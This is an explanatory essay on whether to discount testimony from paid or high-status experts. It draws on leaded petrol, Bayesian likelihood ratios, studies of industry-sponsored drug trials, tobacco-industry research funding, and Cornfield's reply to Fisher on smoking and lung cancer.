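# Interested and High-Status Experts: Whether to Discount Their Testimony, and Whether Discounting Corrects Bias

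## What counts as a conflict of interest, and what is discounting?

An interested expert is a specialist who stands to gain or lose by their conclusions, such as a researcher on a drug company's payroll or a professor whose reputation depends on a disputed theory. A high-status expert is one whom people believe partly because of rank, such as an academic chair, a prize or a famous employer. Listeners who cannot check the science themselves have to decide how to treat these facts. Some people hold that only the evidence matters, whoever presents it. Others give a paid expert's word less weight or refuse to hear it. This disagreement occurs in law, medicine, philosophy and the history of science. Much of it is empirical, because it depends on how often such experts are wrong and how listeners respond when they learn of the stake.

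Leaded petrol is a case whose outcome is known. In June 1966 Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, told a United States Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie that lead from petrol was not a present hazard to the public. The transcript, *Air Pollution Abatement* (Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution, 1966), shows that Kehoe was open about his ties. He had been medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, from 1925 to 1958, and the makers and distributors of such additives had paid for most of the research. A week later Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, told the senators nearly the opposite. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) compares the two men. Kehoe had found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was a natural part of the body. But his comparison groups were workers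 in the same plant who did not handle the additive, and Mexican villagers who ate from dishes containing lead. Patterson, working in a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-water tuna and Greenland ice. He concluded that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

Muskie could not repeat any of this, but he could ask whether a harmless substitute for lead would be better for health. He had to ask four times before Kehoe agreed that he would choose certain safety over any risk.

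Needleman writes that almost all later research bore Patterson out, and that blood lead levels fell by 80% once refiners took lead out of petrol. But Needleman knew and admired Patterson, so he may not be an impartial source. Patterson had also been paid by the industry himself, through a large contract with the American Petroleum Institute that he said lapsed after he rebuffed visitors from Ethyl. And one case can't show how often paid experts are wrong.

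### Testimony, expertise and status

Both men gave testimony, which in philosophy means any statement, formal or not, that a hearer may accept on the speaker's word. Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before accepting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer has a right to believe anyone they have no reason to doubt. This disagreement hardly mattered for Muskie. As Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts*, a default right to believe cannot help a hearer whose two experts contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both and has to look for facts about the speakers.

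Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, more than the vast majority of people do, and who can work out true answers to new questions in it. A reputational expert is anyone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. Status is a matter of reputation, and consists of posts, titles and honours and the deference they bring. Kehoe had high status. He told Muskie that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", and Needleman argues that Kehoe's central mistake lasted so long because of the protection his reputation gave.

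Credibility, meaning how far listeners believe a witness, is therefore different from reliability, meaning how often the witness is right. Listeners gave Kehoe more credit than his measurements deserved, but they can also give a reliable speaker too little. Some philosophers treat this as an injustice to the speaker, and it also deprives the listener of true information.

A novice can rarely observe an expert's reliability directly. Goldman lists five kinds of indirect evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks that track records may be the best of these and that interests are often among the easiest to discover. That ease explains much of the appeal of asking who paid, but evidence that is easy to find can still be weak. *No Trespassing! Abandoning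 the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement between conflicting experts.

### Conflict of interest

The usual definition in medicine comes from a 2009 National Academies chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. By this definition, professionals have a conflict of interest when their situation could let a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, distort their judgement about a primary one, such as valid research or a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, so pointing it out does not accuse the person of anything.

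Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money. The National Academies committee thought money was easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, but did not think it more corrupting. Other definitions are broader. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* covers ideological interests as well as financial ones, and Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, distinguish five kinds of conflict. They presented short hypothetical cases to economists and a sample of the American public, and found that learning of a conflict reduced trust in a paper by 28% on average.

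| Kind of conflict | What the expert stands to gain or lose | A case from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Fees, grants, shares | The author of a study of a trading strategy took money from a firm that uses such strategies |
| Career | Jobs and appointments | The author would like a seat on a corporate board |
| Data access | Use of data that someone else controls | A company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results |
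| Reputational | Standing that rests on earlier findings | An author who writes on taxes has a record of results in one direction |
| Ideological | The success of a cause or party | The author of a study of abortion access has given over $10,000 to one party's candidates |

Nearly everyone has a conflict under a list this long. Kehoe had financial, professional and reputational stakes. Patterson's reputation depended on his distinction between typical and natural levels of lead, and he had strong moral convictions about the industry; he later wrote that it was intrinsically wrong to mine and smelt such a toxic substance on such a large scale. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a listener should do when all the experts may have biases, or when nobody knows which of them do, and suspects that this is the ordinary situation. There is also a case for using the term more narrowly.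 Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, holds that "conflict of interest" has long had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy.

The broad list is still usable if conflicts come in degrees, as the National Academies committee argued. The likelihood of undue influence grows with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the expert's latitude in making decisions. By that measure, Kehoe had a more serious conflict than the other witness, because he had spent 33 years as Ethyl's medical director and ran the laboratory that produced most of the data.

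### How an interest can mislead without a lie

A sponsor's interest can lead listeners to a wrong answer even when no one lies. Lying does happen, but people often treat a conflict of interest as if it were only a polite name for suspected lying.

Another is honest motivated reasoning, in which a person who wants a certain conclusion sincerely believes the evidence for it is stronger than it is. Research offers many opportunities for this. The lead investigator of a clinical trial decides which patients are eligible, which outcomes count, whether to blame the drug when a patient gets worse, and which statistical analyses to run. Even if every decision is honest, a slight bias in each can change the result. The committee noted that small gifts may influence a person's decisions, and that the person may not be aware of it.

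The third possibility is that a sponsor chooses the question and unbiased researchers answer it. By Needleman's account, industry provided nearly all the money for lead research for about 50 years and measured the harm by counting deaths and cases of severe brain damage. Such a count can be accurate without showing whether small doses harm children.

It is hard to tell these apart from outside. Kehoe told the senators that lead in Cincinnati's air had declined. Needleman writes that he did not mention that a larger share of the early samples than of the later ones had come from industrial sites. Kehoe may have hidden this, or he may have been so convinced of his conclusion that he thought it trivial. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Penalties for false statements may deter lying but will not correct sincere bias. If the sponsor's influence was in choosing the question,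 trusting the study less does not help, because the study is right and the missing evidence would have to come from another study that nobody paid for.

### Five responses

The simplest response to an expert's conflict of interest is to ignore it. In 1970 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, began a study of airborne lead, and employees of DuPont and Ethyl wrote parts of the draft. When a fellow consultant objected, a staff member answered that people served on such panels as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Experts accused of a conflict often argue similarly that people should judge their work rather than their finances. That is a good argument when the audience can judge the work, but the National Academies committee replied that most of the people affected by a decision cannot, and that those who can may be able to do so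 only after the damage is done.

Disclosure means telling listeners about the interest so they can adjust for it. Kehoe disclosed his interest in some detail, but Muskie still had to work out what the information was worth. Discounting is a further step, in which the listener gives a report less weight because of who made it.

Exclusion means refusing to hear the witness at all, as courts long did with witnesses who had a stake in the verdict. It also loses whatever the witness knows. A committee that barred Kehoe would have excluded the man who held almost all the data on lead. The National Academies committee would sometimes let a scientist help design a trial of his or her own patented discovery, because nobody else may know how to administer it safely.

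The remaining option is to change who pays, by funding the research publicly or by routing a company's money through an institution that oversees the work. This is meant to make the witness more reliable, whereas ignoring, discounting and excluding affect only how the listener treats the testimony.

### Discounting in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the idea of discounting exact. Its simplest form uses odds:

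odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the witness would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

Suppose a listener thinks a fuel additive is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. An expert then says it is safe. Such experts call 80% of safe additives safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. The expert's report is therefore four times as likely if the additive is safe as if it is unsafe. Multiplying the original odds by 4 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

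Now the listener learns that the manufacturer pays the expert. Suppose that experts paid this way call 40% of unsafe additives safe and still call 80% of safe ones safe. The likelihood ratio falls to 80/40, or 2, and the listener should end at odds of 2 to 1, about 67%, that the additive is safe. If paid experts called 80% of unsafe additives safe, the ratio would be 1, and the listener would stay at 50%, because the expert would be just as likely to call the additive safe if it were unsafe.

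To discount a report is to lower its likelihood ratio towards 1. A report with a ratio of 1 has no effect on belief, so discounting a report all the way to 1 is equivalent to excluding it. A ratio below 1 goes beyond discounting, because it treats the report as evidence against what the expert said. A listener who concludes that an additive must be dangerous because its maker's expert called it safe has used a ratio below 1, which would be right only if these experts said "safe" more often of unsafe additives than of safe ones. Discounting a report also doesn't change the other evidence, so if that evidence had already put the odds at 9 to 1, a worthless report from a paid witness leaves them there.

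Status enters the same calculation as a reason to raise the ratio rather than lower it. In numerical terms, the earlier distinction between credibility and reliability is between the ratio a listener applies to a witness, which reflects credibility, and the ratio the listener should apply, which is determined by reliability.

Goldman uses likelihood ratios to work out what a second expert's agreement adds. Suppose the first expert's testimony has put the odds of a claim at 4 to 1. If the second expert reaches the same view independently and also has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, the agreement adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. This can happen without blind loyalty. When a field draws most of its money and data from one source, as lead research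 did, agreement among many experts may be little better evidence than the testimony of one.

The 40% figure for paid experts was invented for the example, and the right discount depended on it. If payment made no difference to how often experts were wrong, the right discount would be zero, and a listener who discounted their testimony anyway would lose good evidence. Even if payment does make a difference, listeners may discount too much or too little, or discount only the experts who disclose their payments. Whether discounting is a good habit therefore depends on whether interest and status do in fact predict error, and whether adjusting for them brings listeners closer to the truth.

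## Do paid experts reach different conclusions?

Medicine has the best evidence on this question, because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them and many trials test similar treatments. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, hundreds of studies published since the mid-1990s have examined industry's influence on research. Most test for a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more than other studies of the same question do.

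### The average gap

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices had favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67 would have favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers had usable data on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

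Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Reviewers of trials use checklists for risk of bias, which ask, for example, whether the investigators assigned patients to treatments at random and whether they lost track of many of them. Sponsored studies did as well as others on these items. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. A careful reader who checked only the methods would therefore have had no reason to trust the sponsored studies less. (Reviewers disagree about whether to count funding itself as a risk of bias.)

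Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003) found the same combination earlier, in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*. They found 13 studies that examined methods, and none reported that industry-funded research was worse. But the odds of an outcome that favoured the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded studies. This gap is much bigger than Cochrane's. If half of independent studies were favourable, about 80% of sponsored ones would be.

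*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, still relies on the 34% figure from 2017. Newer studies have mixed results. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with other funders as well. A study of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between industry involvement and the size of the effect, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed a link.

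Nutrition research shows a similar pattern. In *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, Katan (2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

Funded and independent studies may differ in ways other than funding, which weakens all these averages. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that such comparisons are often at risk of confounding and reporting bias. Confounding could exaggerate or hide the funding effect. A trial without company funding can also have an author who takes consulting fees from the industry, which would make the measured gap too small. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues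 (2017) found in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* that two-thirds of 195 drug studies had a principal investigator with financial ties to the industry.

### What the pooled figures rest on

Barrios and colleagues, whose survey measured how much a conflict of interest reduces trust, also pooled 53 medical papers to see whether the distrust was justified. The odds of finding a statistically significant benefit for the sponsor were 1.39 times as high in sponsored studies, which by their conversion would raise a 50% chance of a favourable finding to 58%. They report that sponsored studies are 1.4 times as likely to find such benefits, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The odds ratio was 1.26 for randomised trials, 2.09 for studies of cost-effectiveness and 22.4 for what they call observational studies. They suggest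 that trials leave less room for bias because investigators have to register them in advance and follow accepted protocols.

The papers behind these numbers support neither of them. If the numbers were right, a reader could almost ignore who sponsored a randomised trial, but should almost disregard a sponsored observational study.

An observational study normally means one that follows people without assigning them a treatment. The 22.4 comes from ten papers, and five of those examined review articles, meta-analyses or clinical guidelines. Another dealt with experiments on animals. Six of the ten measured what authors concluded, not whether their results were statistically significant. The counts that Barrios and colleagues give for some of them show how large the gaps were:

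| Publications compared | Favourable to industry, among those with industry ties | Favourable to industry, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Review articles on passive smoking | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 |
| Publications on indoor tanning | 39 of 50 | 27 of 620 |
| Meta-analyses of antidepressants | 53 of 54 | 74 of 131 |
| Papers on second-hand smoke in one journal | 28 of 34 | 4 of 15 |
| Systematic reviews of influenza drugs | 7 of 8 | 5 of 24 |
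| Reviews of hormone therapy for menopause | 6 of 41 | 1 of 9 |

The indoor-tanning paper has the most influence on the combined ratio, which falls from 22.4 to about 12 without it. That is still very large. But the ratio mostly measures how people with industry ties interpret a body of evidence, so we can infer little from it about a sponsored study that follows patients for ten years.

The small figure for randomised trials, 1.26, has a worse problem, because it depends mostly on one doubtful entry. The pooling method gives more weight to more precise estimates, and a 2010 analysis of antidepressant trials by Gartlehner and colleagues carries about 82% of the weight among the trials. Its entry is an odds ratio of 1.07, with a margin of error far too narrow for the 26 trials listed beside it. The listed results don't fit the ratio either. Thirteen of the 20 sponsored trials were favourable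 and none of the six others were, which could not produce an odds ratio near 1.07. That number probably measures something else. Leaving it out and keeping the same weights for the rest raises the pooled ratio for trials from about 1.3 to about 3.2, and the overall ratio from 1.39 to about 1.9. The 1.26 therefore greatly understates the funding effect in randomised trials.

### Do companies simply test better drugs?

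A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average. A company spending that much will try to pick drugs that work, so its trials would turn out well even if everyone involved were honest. This is the best objection to the figures so far, and pooling more papers doesn't resolve it.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs that had different funders. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then paid for a series of trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials of the same two drugs.

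Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Trials of paroxetine against a placebo illustrate the method. In those sponsored by the drug's maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, against 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine and placebo is the difference between the two advantages, or 14 points.

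Across all the pairs, a drug's measured advantage over the alternatives in its trial was 49% larger when its maker was involved (sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to an average advantage of 0.35). A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come out as the best treatment in its trial, on a base of 39%.

Oostrom partly agrees with the objection. Companies choose to test more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and they test them against weaker competitors. Both practices inflate the difference between funded and independent trials in a simple comparison, but neither can affect a comparison of trials that test the same drugs.

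Trials between rival companies show this even more clearly. If Effexor is better than Prozac, it should tend to win whoever funds the trial. Yet when Oostrom used only differences among industry-funded trials, the sponsorship effect was 83% of the average advantage, up from 39% when industry trials were compared with unsponsored ones. We would expect this if each company's funding shifted results towards its own drug. Heres and colleagues (2006) had reported a similar pattern in head-to-head trials of antipsychotics, which tended to favour whichever drug the sponsor made, even though two drugs can't each be better than the other.

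For a given pair of drugs, Oostrom found that sponsored trials were similar to others in number of patients, length and dose. This weakens another version of the objection, that companies get more statistically significant results without any bias because they run larger, better trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. Oostrom also measured the size of the benefit, not just its significance. Sponsored trials did tend to take place earlier in a drug's life, when a lucky result might have helped it win approval, but restricting the analysis to trials after approval reduced the sponsorship effect by only 15%.

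The study covers only one branch of medicine, in which an observer usually judges whether the patient has improved. The antipsychotic trials were also too few to show a clear effect by themselves. Even so, the study gives much better evidence than the pooled averages do that money, and not just product quality, changes published results.

### Choosing the question, the comparator and the dose

A sponsor can influence research before there are any data by choosing which questions to study, as happened in lead research. The comparisons above would not detect this influence, because they compare different answers to the same question, which is impossible when only one side has studied it.

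The choice of comparator is easier to study. A mediocre drug can look good against a placebo or a weak competitor, even in a scientifically flawless trial. Oostrom's finding that sponsors pick weaker competitors is direct evidence that they influence results this way. Lexchin and colleagues named inappropriate comparators and publication bias as the two likely explanations for the funding effect. Sponsors may also choose a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

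The choice of dose and patients can have the same effect. Oostrom gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. An unsponsored 1996 analysis found it more effective than a placebo for mild and moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Pfizer's researchers complained that the earlier work had used inadequate doses of the standard antidepressants. Critics replied that the patients in the Pfizer trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's advocates didn't claim it worked for such patients. Both results could have been accurate for the patients studied.

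In trials of psychiatric drugs generally, these choices seem to matter less once the comparator is fixed. Oostrom estimated that observable features such as dose, trial length and patients' age explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the true share could be as high as 45%. The data also lacked some features that a sponsor might use, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

### Analysis and judgement

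An investigator can analyze the same data in several ways and keep the analysis that gives the desired result. If this were common, an unusual number of trials would have results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for such a cluster among the main outcomes of drug trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found none in the trials as a whole. Oostrom found weak signs of clustering in published psychiatric trials, but they appeared in sponsored and unsponsored results alike. So there is little evidence that sponsors get their advantage in drug trials by choosing analyses that move individual results past the threshold.

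Drug trials follow fixed protocols, but most expert testimony relies on judgement. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) is the best test of how a paying client affects that judgement. Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offenders, from the same case files, on two standard tests of the risk that an offender will commit further sexual crimes. The researchers led a randomly chosen group of the experts to believe that they were working for the prosecution and the rest to believe that they were working for the defence.

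Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, the average prosecution expert gives a higher score than roughly 80% of defence experts. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two tests.

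Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the two groups should have been alike before they opened the files. No lawyer had chosen a sympathetic expert, and nobody had designed or suppressed a study, which leaves the experts' own judgement as the explanation for the difference in scores. Lying seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, since a single consultation gave the experts little reason to lie. In an interview for Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie said that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". The experiment can't show which side's scores were more accurate, because every expert had a side.

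### Selective reporting

A sponsor can also run honest trials and publish only the favorable ones. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck, and a working drug has an 80% chance of passing. If a company announces one trial in advance and the drug passes, the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16, which is strong evidence that the drug works. If the company can instead run 20 trials and publish only a success, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because a working drug is almost certain to pass at least one trial but a useless drug has a 64% chance of doing so. The published trial may be sound in either case, so a checklist of its methods would not reveal the difference.

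Selective publication seems to be the main way sponsorship affects results in Oostrom's data. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if they made the sponsor's drug look good, and the link between good results and publication was much weaker for unsponsored trials. Oostrom also had data from 77 unpublished trials. Counting each of them once alongside the published trials reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.

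Many more trials are probably missing. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials that investigators registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom's data had results for only 23%. If only a quarter of all trials are visible, and the hidden ones resemble the 77 known unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect would shrink by about 90%. Oostrom says this calculation is rough, and the hidden trials may not resemble the known ones. But the effect also became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring investigators to register trials before enrolling patients. That fits an explanation based on missing trials, although other rules and habits were changing at the same time.

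### Wording

Readers often read an article's conclusion and skip its results, so favorable wording in the conclusion can by itself benefit a sponsor. In Cochrane's review, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83, though this figure is based on only six papers.

Krauth and colleagues (2014), whose comparison Barrios and colleagues include in their table, examined preclinical studies of statins, the laboratory work that comes before tests on patients. Industry-funded studies had favourable results less often than the others (9 of 17 against 18 of 25) but favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19 against 21 of 28). The numbers are small enough for chance to explain either difference, but the results also show that a funding effect is not inevitable.

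There is also evidence against this route. A 2017 review by Chiu and colleagues looked at "spin", meaning language that makes results seem better than they are. Spin is common even in unsponsored science, and the same table gives it an odds ratio of 0.97, which means sponsored and independent authors were about equally prone to it.

### Selection of people

A sponsor doesn't have to influence experts if it can find some who already agree with it. Barrios, Zingales and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Zingales of a panel of prominent economists. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than he or she contributes to the firm. Serving on a board may have changed their opinion, or companies may have preferred to invite economists who already held it.

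The same ambiguity affects the best-known comparison in economics. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared papers by central bankers and academics on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds and other assets to stimulate the economy. The central bankers were in effect evaluating their own employers' policy. Every paper with a central-bank author found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the papers by academics. The average peak effect was 0.28 on a standardised scale in the central-bank papers and 0.11 in the academic papers. Central bankers also used more positive language in their abstracts, and those who reported larger effects on output later had better careers.

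Weale and Wieladek (2022) objected that some of these differences stop being statistically significant when extreme estimates are given less weight. Fabo and colleagues replied, in a paper also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that most of the extreme estimates came from influential central-bank papers in respectable journals. Publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right, but the dispute is about whether central bankers report larger effects, and giving less weight to their largest estimates removes much of what the comparison was meant to measure.

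The link with careers could mean that central banks reward findings they like, which would put pressure on everyone who works there. It could also mean that economists who sincerely believe in the policy are more likely to join a central bank and do well in it. In that case, each paper might be the same as its author would have written at a university, and the difference between the two groups would come from who was hired. Central bankers may also understand the policy better than academics do. The study shows that the two groups differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

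Murrie's experiment is the exception. He assigned experts to sides at random, which ruled out selection, and still found a gap. In a real trial, lawyers choose their experts, so any effect of selection would add to the one he measured.

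## How have historians analysed disputes over scientists paid by industry?

Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies can show that funding shifts the average result, but not what happened in a particular case. Historians can sometimes find that out, because lawsuits and archives have given them letters and memos that sponsors never meant outsiders to read. Tobacco is the case they know best, and many of them use it as a model for other industries. Historians disagree sharply about the sugar industry's payments to heart researchers, which look similar at first.

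### What the tobacco documents revealed

Five studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer appeared within nine months in 1950 (Thun 2005, *When truth is unwelcome*). Four years later, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it, because grants could amplify the scientists who doubted the link and keep a controversy going. The historian Karen Miller, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, calls the committee's early history "indivisible" from that of Hill's firm.

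This strategy did not require anyone to fake data. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes a programme that Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran for the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds. The programme gave about $45 million to medical research, and one of the scientists it supported, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize. Good research on other causes of disease was useful to a company that wanted people to think the causes of cancer were complicated. "Doubt is our product," an executive at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, wrote in a 1969 memo.

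Proctor (2008), in *Agnotology*, helped make the study of how people produce ignorance a field of its own. Tobacco is the field's standard example. *To Know or Better Not to* (2017) identifies five strategies in the tobacco campaign and argues that other interested parties used them too, in disputes over global warming, medicines and the 2008 financial crisis.

According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the documents also revealed that the companies knew that smoking and second-hand smoke were dangerous and that nicotine was addictive, and hid this. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* describes one set of experiments, in which rats that breathed the smoke from a cigarette's burning end did worse than rats that breathed the smoke a smoker inhales. Ragnar Rylander, a professor who received $150,000 a year from Philip Morris,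 discussed the results in a letter to the company's chief scientist.

*British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* traces reports from 1983 and 1986 to the company. They had appeared under the name of J. J. Boddewyn, an academic, without disclosing his ties to the industry. In 1989, years after the reports came out, Boddewyn wrote in a journal, "I am biased", and explained that he had been a paid witness for tobacco companies.

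These discoveries differ in how much they prove. A grant from a cigarette company shows only that the recipient had a conflict of interest. Ghost-writing shows that readers were wrong about whose opinion they were reading. The most damaging documents show companies denying in public what they knew in private. Those denials did not depend on the facts, so they were worthless as evidence.

But most of these documents became public decades later, through whistleblowers and lawsuits. A listener in the 1950s would have known, at most, who funded the scientists.

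### Fisher's hereditary explanation

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was a smoker and a consultant to the tobacco industry. He denied that anyone had shown that smoking causes lung cancer, and collected his arguments in a pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959). Its note on the author lists his medals and professorships and calls the pamphlet "fair-minded". Neither the note nor the preface mentions the consultancy.

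In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), Fisher described Austin Bradford Hill, who had led the main British study of smoking and lung cancer, as a man of "transparent honesty", and agreed that the study had made a good case for further investigation. But he objected that people choose whether to smoke, so the association could arise because smoking causes lung cancer, because lung cancer causes smoking, or because something else causes both. Fisher suggested that some genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

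Fisher had some evidence from twins. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 24% had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of 31 pairs of fraternal twins. A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might simply copy each other. Fisher then obtained records of 53 pairs of identical female twins, 27 of which had been separated at or soon after birth. Smoking habits differed in four of the separated pairs and five of the 26 raised together, so copying did not seem to explain the resemblance.

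Fisher also pointed to a finding in the early data that lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled. He wrote that anyone who believed cigarettes caused cancer should also believe that inhaling the smoke protected against it.

The twins were good evidence that genes affect smoking, but no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer, as Fisher's hypothesis also required. Fisher also admitted that heredity could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common. He thought smoking couldn't explain it either, because women had taken up cigarettes faster than men while lung cancer had risen faster in men. He overlooked the long delay between starting to smoke and developing cancer, and lung cancer in women did rise steeply some decades later.

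### Cornfield's answer

Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the critics in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). In a commentary on the paper, Zwahlen writes that the hardest argument to answer was that some unknown factor explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and his colleagues could not examine a factor that nobody had identified, so they worked out how strong it would have to be to explain the link.

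Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let p be the share of smokers who carry the gene and q the share of non-smokers who do. Then

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (1 + p(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + q(k − 1))

If a gene that raises lung cancer risk is more common in smokers, their risk could be higher than non-smokers' even if smoking were harmless. The ratio of the two risks would rise with the gene's effect, but it could never exceed the ratio of the gene's frequency in smokers to its frequency in non-smokers. It also couldn't exceed the factor by which the gene multiplies risk, even if every smoker carried the gene and no non-smoker did. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the gene could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common in smokers and multiplied the risk at least ninefold.

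Barely meeting both of those minimum requirements isn't enough. If a gene multiplied the risk by ten, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried it, smokers would have only 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. Fisher's explanation is much harder to defend for heavy smokers, whose risk was about 60 times that of non-smokers. Even if every heavy smoker carried the gene, no more than one non-smoker in 60 could carry it.

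This shows that such a gene would need an effect as large as the one people attributed to cigarettes, not that no such gene exists. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes a passage telling the gene's proponents that "no such agent has been found or suggested". Fisher was right that some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer. In *A Variant Associated with Nicotine Dependence, Lung Cancer and Peripheral Arterial Disease*, Thorgeirsson and colleagues (2008) identified a variant linked to both, but it raised the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%.

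Cornfield and colleagues also addressed the suspicion that the studies had started with unrepresentative groups of people. If that had created the link, the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should have drawn closer over time, but the gap grew. They also rejected the demand to wait for more research. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* quotes their remark that it was a "novel" doctrine for science that one must never assess what is known until the last evidence is in.

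### What would discounting Fisher have added?

The reply to Fisher did not rely on his finances, and would have worked equally well against an unpaid graduate student making the same argument. It also applies to hidden factors other than heredity, and statisticians still use versions of it to calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away a result. If journals had refused to print Fisher because of his consultancy, the hereditary explanation would still have been possible, and researchers might have had less reason to work out why it failed.

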